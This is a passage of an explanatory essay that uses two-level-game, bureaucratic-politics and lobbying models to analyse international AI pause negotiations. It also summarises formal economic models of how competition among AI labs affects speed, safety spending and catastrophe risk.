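Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, also used the conjecture in empirical research, applying it to European successes in trade talks with Washington. European negotiators have often had a strong constraint to point to. When Putnam wrote, for example, any change to Europe's common farm policy required every member government's approval.

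### When ratifiers bargain too

In the pause example, the lab can only accept or reject one offer. Some models give ratifiers more options. In Mo's 1994 model, which Humphreys describes in *Strategic Ratification* (2007), domestic coalitions form as part of the game. The players divide a prize, and a domestic player can reject a division in the hope of making the next proposal itself. A demanding domestic player can help the home negotiator, because foreigners then gain less by holding out. But if one domestic player has a veto, an increase in its demands can be harmful. Humphreys attributes these effects to the possibility that a domestic rival will take over the negotiation. Without that possibility, the need for ratification makes no difference in Mo's model.

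In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers. Ratifiers never become negotiators, but a ratifier can reject a tolerable deal because it expects a better one in the next round. It can therefore change the outcome even if it prefers every possible deal to no deal, in which case a win-set places no limit on the negotiators.

A ratifier's power comes from its patience. Suppose two negotiators are splitting a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 80 cents today. If the foreign negotiator makes the first offer, the home negotiator gets 44 cents. If the deal also needs approval from a ratifier at home, who receives a small cut of the home negotiator's share and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents, the offer rises to 79 cents under Humphreys's formula, because the ratifier would rather wait than approve anything less. Without a cut, the ratifier would gain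 nothing by waiting, and the offer would stay at 44 cents.

The ratifier can also hurt both negotiators. In another example, the negotiators disagree about one issue but agree about a second, and the ratifier disagrees with them both about the second. One negotiator wins the ratifier's approval partly by giving way on that second issue. The negotiators' payoffs are about 8.3 and 9.7, compared with 9 and 10 without the ratifier. A lab might do something similar by demanding legal immunity that neither government wanted to grant, in return for supporting a pause. The ratifier hurts both negotiators only when they are impatient and have little room to divide the gains, so this result is an exception in the model.

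How well this model fits a lab depends on what the lab wants. Humphreys assumes that delay hurts everyone and that no deal is the worst outcome. That might describe a lab that fears a catastrophe and wants a pause on good terms. The simpler win-set model better describes a lab that would rather keep racing, since that lab loses nothing from delay.

### Why doves pay more than hawks

How much a leader must concede at home to win approval for a deal also depends on who the leader is. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove could have gone to China too, but would have had to concede more than Richard Nixon did. Their argument qualifies the common view that only a committed anti-communist like Nixon could have gone, because nobody suspected him of being soft.

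In one model of arms control, a politician's payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). Here m is the share of national resources spent on the military, f is the rival's share, and g is higher for more hawkish politicians. The first term is what remains for other uses, and the second is the country's influence relative to its rival, weighted by g. If the rival spends 25%, a politician with g = 1 wants to spend 25% too, while a more dovish one with g = 0.64 wants to spend only 15%.

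The president knows whether the rival is likely to honour a treaty, but most senators do not. A hawkish president would sign only a safe treaty, so a hawk's signature reassures them. A dovish president who would like to cut spending even if the rival cut nothing might sign either way, so senators look for reassurance from a well-informed colleague, often one more hawkish than they are. That colleague can demand a concession from the president in return for an endorsement. The endorsement is still informative after the president makes the concession, because the colleague would have demanded more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

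Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements. In 1972 Nixon won Senate approval for both parts of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, by 88 votes to 2. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had demanded new weapons, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

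Carter needed more help with SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn offered to support the treaty if the defence budget grew by at least 4 to 5% in real terms. Carter had requested 3%, and he resisted for months before announcing an increase of around 4% in December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty. George W. Bush and Barack Obama followed a similar pattern. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed the Senate unanimously, while Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win 71 votes for New START in 2010.

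Four agreements are too few to distinguish distrust of doves from ordinary partisanship. In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like one who is more hawkish. Soviet behaviour also worsened during the SALT II debate, which would have made approval harder for any president to win.

Hawks can do worse than doves in international negotiations. In the model of *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a hawk has more leverage to renegotiate a deal after an election. If voters choose leaders based on what they expect them to do next, that leverage can lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries or, in extreme cases, to accept a worse deal than a dove would.

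For a pause in AI, the kind of concessions a leader makes to win domestic approval matters as much as their size. Doves usually offered extra military effort in areas that the treaty did not cover. A cautious leader who wanted to pause the training of the largest models might likewise have to promise more military AI or more data centres, which would offset part of the slowdown.

### How many labs have to agree?

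The pause example had one pivotal lab. Suppose instead that A has five labs, whose ideal pauses are 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 months and who accept pauses of up to 0, 2, 4, 16 and 20 months. If the deal needs the support of three labs, the result is 4 months, because the labs with ideals of 2, 8 and 10 months all accept it. If it needs four, the result is 2 months. If it needs all five, there is no pause, because one lab rejects a pause of any length.

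These rules may apply at different stages of the same deal. Support from three labs might be enough to pass a law, but the pause requires all five to stop work. Putnam's definition of ratification covers both endorsing an agreement and implementing it, and implementing it can require more consent. If the lab with an ideal of 0 keeps working, the other four fall behind it and may no longer want the pause, since they had agreed to one that applied to everyone. Government B would also see research continuing in A, and might resume its own.

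The labs don't all have to agree if the government can make unwilling ones comply. The labs with ideals of 0 and 1 would then stop for 4 months despite having opposed the law. A holdout's consent also matters less if the lab is too far behind, or has too few chips, to exploit the pause.

The domestic support a deal needs may depend on whether it pauses releases or research. A pause on releases, which Washington and Beijing could probably enforce, might need only enough support to become policy. Neither government has tried to impose a pause on research, and a single determined lab could decide whether one holds.

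A government with power over its labs would find it easier to reach a deal, but it would lose the excuse that the labs won't accept the terms. If A can overrule all five labs, the result goes back to 6 months when A proposes and 12 when B does. Putnam made the same point about dictatorships, whose diplomats find it harder to claim that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a bad deal. Chinese negotiators could struggle to convince the other side that DeepSeek would never agree to a long pause, even if it were true.

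## How do agencies and industry lobbies shape a state's position?

A two-level game begins with what each government wants, such as a 6-month or 18-month pause. Agencies argue over that preference inside the government, while companies try to influence it from outside. A unitary-state model takes the preference as given.

### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), explains the decision with three models of how governments act.

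The rational actor model, like the unitary-state model, treats a government as one player, so an analyst can work out its aims from its actions. Two specialists on Soviet strategy, for instance, argued that Moscow could have defended Cuba with far fewer medium-range missiles, and concluded that its real aim was to reduce America's lead in nuclear weapons.

In the organisational process model, a government is a set of large organisations that follow routines, and leaders can choose only from what those organisations are ready to do. For example, US officials decided on October 4, 1962 to send a plane over western Cuba, but the flight didn't happen until ten days later. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force spent part of that time arguing over whose pilots would fly.

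Routines also influenced the choice of a blockade. Kennedy and most of his advisers first preferred a limited air strike on the missiles. The Air Force instead adapted an existing plan for a massive attack that would also hit airports and storage depots. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so planners assumed that destroying them would take extensive bombing. A closer look did not come until the second week. It showed that moving the missiles took six days, which made a limited strike a serious option again.

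Kennedy also told the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba to give Soviet leaders more time to think. Allison inferred from where the Navy boarded the first ship that it had not moved the line, though he admitted his account was partly speculative. If he was right, a president could not be sure of controlling his own navy in a nuclear crisis, let alone a private company's research.

The bureaucratic politics model treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and opinions. On this account, the US chose a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because the defence secretary Robert McNamara, the president's brother Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen all backed it. Graham Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game in which several players share control of the black pieces. One of them might sacrifice a knight for no gain to the team because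 the move makes his own rook more important.

### Can a president overrule the officials?

Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), objected that bureaucratic politics models hide the president's power. Bureaucratic theorists held that officials' jobs determine their views. But during the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was much less eager to use force than the generals, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy's department gave him no claim to a role at all.

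Presidents also choose most of the people who argue in front of them, decide whom to listen to, and can dismiss those who disagree. When Kennedy's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the loss of an American plane, he vetoed the strike. Krasner accepted that agencies sometimes make policy on their own, but thought they did so when a president was not paying attention. He also worried that blaming the bureaucracy gives leaders an excuse for their own failures.

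Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found Allison's models too vague to test properly. They sorted models of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. The organisational and bureaucratic models could fall into the same category, so it is hard to say what evidence would favour one over the other. The bureaucratic model also has so many variables that isolating the effect of any one is almost impossible. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

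Bendor and Hammond make two points that are useful for thinking about AI. Officials who share a goal can still fight over policy because they disagree about what will achieve it. A president may also bargain with subordinates instead of giving them orders, because they have supporters outside the executive branch, such as in Congress, or know things the president does not. AI companies can supply officials with both political support and information.

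### What lobbying can buy

*Protection for Sale* (1994), a study of tariffs by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, gives a more precise model. A government chooses the policy that maximises *C* + *aW*, where *C* is the total political contributions it receives, *W* is the welfare of the whole public, including the firms, and *a* is the weight the government gives to welfare. Each lobby offers contributions that depend on the policy chosen. If those offers match what each policy is worth to the lobby, the government acts as though it gave organised groups a weight of 1 + *a* and everyone else a weight of *a*.

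Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a chipmaker sell advanced chips to a rival country. In this invented example, the chipmaker would gain 8 and public welfare would fall by 10. If the government gives public welfare half the weight it gives contributions (a = 0.5), it counts that fall as a loss of 5, so the chipmaker can win permission by contributing 5. Labs that fear foreign competition may pay to keep the ban on sales.

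| Who lobbies | Policy | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Ban | 0 |
| The chipmaker alone | Exports | 5 |
| The chipmaker, against labs that would lose 2 from exports | Exports | 7 |
| The chipmaker, against labs that would lose 6 from exports | Ban | 3 |

In the third case the chipmaker has to outbid the labs and make up for the harm to the public. In the last case it would need to pay 11, more than exports are worth to it. The labs pay 3 because the chipmaker would offer up to 8 and the government already prefers the ban by 5.

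Firms that want the same policy can jointly pay for changes that none would pay for alone. For example, two labs might each gain 4 from scrapping a safety rule, while scrapping it would reduce public welfare by 10. If the government gives public welfare a weight of a = 0.5 relative to payments from firms, it would require 5 to scrap the rule. Neither lab would pay that alone, but together they would, because their combined gain is 8. If a were 1, the price would be 10 and the rule would survive.

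Grossman and Helpman's model predicts that policy will favour the industry most where firms agree and the people it harms are unorganised. Many safety rules fit this description, because the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on everyone else, is spread across the public. Where firms oppose each other, as they do over chip exports, their demands partly cancel out. If everyone belonged to a lobby, the result in the model would be free trade, though politicians would still collect contributions.

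How far money explains policy depends on how much weight the government gives to public welfare relative to political contributions. When the economists Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted Grossman and Helpman's lobbying model to American trade barriers in 1999, they estimated that the government gave welfare many times more weight. If the same is true of AI policy, a company may achieve more by changing what officials believe is good for the country than by giving them money.

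### How narrow interests produce an aggressive policy

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers take on more enemies than they can handle because of logrolling, a trade of support in which each group gets the policy it cares about most and tolerates the others'. In Germany before the First World War, landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain. The army wanted offensive war plans that threatened France. Together, these policies left Germany with more enemies than any of the groups had wanted.

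A small invented example shows why groups agree to support each other's policies. Three groups each have a favourite policy that provokes a foreign rival. Each policy benefits its sponsor by 5, but harms every group, including the sponsor, by 1 and the rest of the public by 6. A group does best if only its own policy is adopted, for a net gain of 4. If it can get that policy only by supporting the other two, it still gains 2, while the rest of the public loses 18.

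If each policy instead cost every group 2, the full package would leave each group 1 worse off than having no policies. They might still support it if they underestimated the danger. In Snyder's account, groups promote "myths of empire", such as the belief that a rival is about to strike or that aggression will make it back down. Their privileged information helps them do this. A navy, for example, knows more than voters do about foreign fleets. Leaders may come to believe these myths themselves, or find that the public believes them and will not let them retreat.

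Snyder thought democracies were less prone to this, because voters who are harmed by a reckless policy can remove the people responsible. That protection is weaker for AI, since voters cannot easily check what a lab says about its unreleased models or what officials say about China's.

### Who promoted the race with China?

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who promoted the idea of an AI race with China between 2017 and 2025. Liu set out much of the argument in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which compares what companies and officials said about China with the policies they wanted at the time. The article draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, contract and donation records, and interviews with China specialists.

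American fears grew after China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using those fears for their own purposes.

| Actor | What it wanted | How it invoked China |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fewer rules | Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions could leave America behind Chinese competitors |
| Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Its chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America |
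| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a Californian safety-testing bill in 2024 | It funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| OpenAI | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules | Its 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Its chief executive warned that China could overtake America by building powerful AI first |
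| Nvidia | Freer chip exports | It argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 resembled a logroll among several of these groups. It promised fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure, pressure against state AI laws and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. Each promise could please a different part of the industry, and the plan presented them all as ways to win the race. But Liu's article does not show the groups agreeing to support one another, as Snyder's mechanism requires. Companies can each invoke the race separately because the argument works. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done.

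The article also argues that the story misdescribes China. The government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than American labs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also includes the argument that the race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies.

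This evidence shows who used the race story more clearly than it shows what difference they made. Officials do not believe everything companies tell them. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Donations are also hard to interpret. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but they wanted different things, and a gift does not show what the giver received in return.

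Liu's article also shares a funder with some of the groups it criticises. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer and supports the organisation where Liu is a resident journalist. It also funded two research organisations that Liu names as influences on the Biden administration's policy. The article discloses these ties.

### Why officials might see a race without any lobbying

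Some officials had their own reasons to think that America was in a race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the idea of a race, because they saw AI's military and civilian uses as vital to national security. According to Axios reporters quoted by Transformer, background conversations with President Biden's top officials always "came back to China". This suggests that the officials believed what they were saying, although they were talking to reporters rather than speaking in private.

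Governments can have a motive to race even without pressure from companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. If superintelligence might allow whoever builds it first to dominate the world, each government has reason to fear the other's progress, even if both would prefer to go slowly. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but warn that American policy could provoke it to start. Lobbying could worsen the dilemma by persuading officials that the other side is already racing.

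Corporate money alone does not easily explain the export controls of October 2022, since Nvidia opposed them and an industry association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted tighter ones. Transformer traces the work behind the controls to a few officials and researchers with links to a Washington think tank and the White House science office. They were motivated partly by concern about AGI. After ChatGPT's release, key Biden officials became more worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Restricting China's supply of chips made sense on those assumptions.

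Several of Trump's officials wanted to beat China but did not see the contest as a race to build AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as the world running on American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. In 2025 the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which angered national security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

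This is the situation Bendor and Hammond described, in which people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. It also supports Krasner, because export policy shifted after a new president chose different officials. But companies can influence that choice. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Such people may share the views of both the president and their former industry, which makes it hard to say whose influence is greater.

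An American commitment to slow down could therefore depend on what a few appointees believe about AGI, and the next president could replace them. Their beliefs can also change in office. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, but after Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities, it ordered agencies to set up a framework for testing frontier models.

### When labs ask for limits

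Some labs have lobbied for rules as well as against them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, endorsed the Illinois safety bill. A lab might support rules because it fears a disaster, wants one predictable standard, or expects the rules to cost its competitors more, and an endorsement alone does not show which. Such endorsements do show that the industry is not always united against regulation. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a divided industry leaves the government freer to follow its own view of the public interest.

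Anthropic supports both global AI governance and chip restrictions on China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance", because a global agreement would need China's cooperation. The two positions are compatible if the restrictions give Washington something to trade for a Chinese promise to slow down, but they conflict if Anthropic would want to keep the restrictions even after such a promise.

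In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) questions whether dropping safety rules would help a country even if the race were real. He disputes three assumptions behind the belief that it would, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". First, he argues that a country that moves faster may not keep its lead, because AI spreads quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, he argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. Third, he argues that an unregulated lead may make a country less safe by helping adversaries spread disinformation, making biological weapons easier to build and encouraging the release of systems that nobody can control.

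In models that treat an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a country needs an agreement before it can be careful without putting itself at a disadvantage. But if Abiri is right, cutting safety harms the country that does it, so a country should keep its safeguards even without a treaty and even if China abandons its own. Domestic politics would then have to explain why governments deregulate anyway. Abiri's explanation is that companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want a simple story, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere.

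His conclusion is stronger than his evidence supports. A small gap can also be a reason to hurry, because a country that is barely ahead can lose its lead by pausing briefly. Much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to limits on training AI. And even a lead of a few months could matter if the first country to build AGI gained permanent power and could control what it had built.

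American claims about a race also affect the debate inside China. Sacks, the New America researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance in AI", had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

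## Do more competing labs make AI development faster and riskier?

A country with no foreign rival could still have an AI race, because its own labs compete with one another. Much of the formal work on such races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, each lab decides how much of its capability to give up for safety. The lab with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety is the chance that no disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing lab gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the labs. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

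In this model, a small lead limits how much safety a lab can choose without being overtaken. Suppose labs know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of s, its chance of avoiding disaster. The second lab can win only by cutting its own safety below s − 0.2. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − 0.2, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is enmity, the share of the payoff a lab loses when a rival wins safely. If e is 0.5, cutting is worthwhile whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If e were 0.25, the leader could choose 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, notes that enmity might be low if coming first brings only a modest advantage or if a disaster would damage an economy that every lab depends on.

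Adding labs usually shrinks the best lab's lead over the second best. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the gap is a third on average with two labs and a sixth with five.

### Speed, safety and a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, or "doom", but slows the firm down. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share of the total into speed, which makes doom more likely once AGI arrives.

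A simplified example shows how competition can shift spending from safety to speed. Suppose labs share a fixed total budget equally, and each divides its share between speed and safety. A lab's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its budget spent on safety. It earns a prize only if it wins and its AGI is safe. With N labs, each does best by spending (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its budget on speed. That is 33% for two labs, 40% for three and 47% for ten. A single lab would spend almost nothing on speed, because no one could take the prize from it. Each added rival gives a lab more to gain from speed.

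Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, but firms still race. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 20. If three firms would create a 30% chance of doom, winning is worth 1 on average. If four would create a 40% chance, winning is worth −2 on average, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others continue faces the same 40% risk with no chance of the prize, for an expected value of −8. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some lab chiefs warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep investing.

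The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical size. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical size. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A tax on chips could increase the risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

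*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms choose when to invest and deploy. In its "suicide region," competition forces firms to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money. Existential risk does not restrain them there, but well-designed legal liability can. Both results depend on the winner gaining a large advantage and on a rival's catastrophe harming even firms that have dropped out.

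### What would make a lab accept a month of delay?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much risk a delay must remove before a competing lab will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize.

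Suppose one of N identical labs is deciding whether to finish a month later. If every lab delayed by a month, the industry's cumulative hazard (a measure of total risk that is close to a probability when it is small) would fall by some amount V. If only that lab delayed, it would fall by only V/N.

The delay has two costs for the lab. It collects its profits later, which costs r, its monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth if it survived. The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition:

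V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule binds every lab equally, so all the labs delay together. They get the full reduction V and their chances of winning do not change, so V only has to reach r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5 for three labs. With this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that delays by a month then loses 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through lower odds of winning. The hurdle is three times that total, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

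The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the gap, and the hazard externality, the risk each lab imposes on others, accounts for the other 0.5.

| Industry | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
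| Four competing labs | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | Limited by the deadline | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even with a research share of 0.06%, the labs finish because their computing power doubles every six months. The common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, which exclude the public's losses from a catastrophe and its gains from faster progress.

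### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

The 75% chance of catastrophe for three labs is an input that Gan took, along with the 18-month takeoff period, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. The 8.3% hurdle therefore follows from an assumed speed, and nobody has measured how much labs value winning.

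The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If the assumed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7%, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. At that level of risk, the common rule cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

The assumed risk also affects how much of the difference comes from competition for the prize. In the baseline, removing prize competition closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, and 39% if it is removed after the hazard externality. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the risk it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over the two orders, prize competition accounts for 65% of the gap in the baseline and 44% if the assumed risk is 25%, so the hazard externality matters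 more in the less dangerous case.

The effect of adding labs depends on whether each new lab brings its own hazard. In the baseline, a fourth lab adds no hazard if every lab keeps the same research share, because the model divides the same total among more labs. If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab then spends less on research in an industry of four than in an industry of three, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five that Gan tested.

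Gan also means something different by "more labs" than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do. Gan's new labs bring their own computing power, as a start-up with new investors would. The earlier model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, divides a fixed pool of computing power among more labs, which is closer to breaking up an existing company.

### One lab's restraint, and publishing everything

One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same share would achieve. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at 10%.

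In Gan's model, rivals might speed up when one lab slows down. When all labs are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of labs and B is the business each surviving lab keeps anyway. That threshold is three times B for three labs and eight times B for four. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, their research shows that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In both models rivals may respond, but in Gan's the response is too weak to replace a common rule.

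Requiring more safety work also leaves the risk high if labs keep racing. If every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to the new maximum of 75%. The risk falls to 53.6%, but under a common rule with the same safety spending it would be 4.1%. Gan therefore predicts that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, will not slow the race.

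Open source has a much larger effect in the model. If every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so each lab faces the same trade-off between time saved and hazard added as the industry as a whole. The labs slow to the pace of the common rule, with an average research share of 0.06%.

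This differs greatly from releasing a model's weights, because a lab that publishes weights after training has already had a head start and can keep its research methods secret. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in Gan's model comes from AI that escapes its developers' control, so the model leaves out the danger that criminals or terrorists would use what the labs publish.

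### Why labs might wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also make labs too slow to deploy. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) model two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deploying first wins a larger market share, but it also reveals whether the technology is safe. Because the firms use similar methods, each learns something from the other's experience, so a firm may wait and let its rival take the risk.

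The result depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. When the probability is lower, firms may race to the bottom, deploying earlier than would maximise their joint profits. When it is higher, they deploy too little because each hopes to learn from the other. When it is higher still, neither deploys, which is also what they would choose together. Fear of missing out can also cause a race to the bottom, with each firm deploying early only because it expects the other to.

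Choi and colleagues find that, overall, a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more similar. Similarity encourages waiting, because each firm can learn more from its rival's experience. But it also means that if one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms are more likely to end up competing and a head start becomes more valuable.

They also find that legal liability gives a single firm the right incentive when the firm bears the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. For example, if customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay a third of the damage. This rule does not solve the problem for two competing firms, because each can still gain by deploying before the other.

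The incentive to wait applies best to reversible failures, because firms in the model withdraw a system that proves unsafe and avoid further harm. Waiting to learn from a rival's failure doesn't help a lab if that failure destroys them both. The incentive is also less relevant to research that labs keep secret, since firms in the model learn from public deployment.

### Can labs slow down by watching each other?

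In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing together at rate g.

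Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the model represents as an effective hazard rate. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing, because the extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between these thresholds, either pacing or constant racing can happen. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A firm facing a hazard rate of 0.9 would prefer that both firms paced, but would still race against a rival that always raced.

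High risk restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while firms in the "suicide region" of Gan's model race despite it. One reason is that danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most advanced firm, so the leader can make everyone safe for a while by slowing down. In Gan's model, each lab creates its own hazard, so a cautious leader is still exposed to the hazards other labs create.

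Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. When the danger is between the two thresholds, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay in seeing each other's progress is short enough. The maximum delay grows quickly with the danger. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay about seven times as long for a hazard of 0.9 as for one of 0.6. They suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators monitor their internal research.

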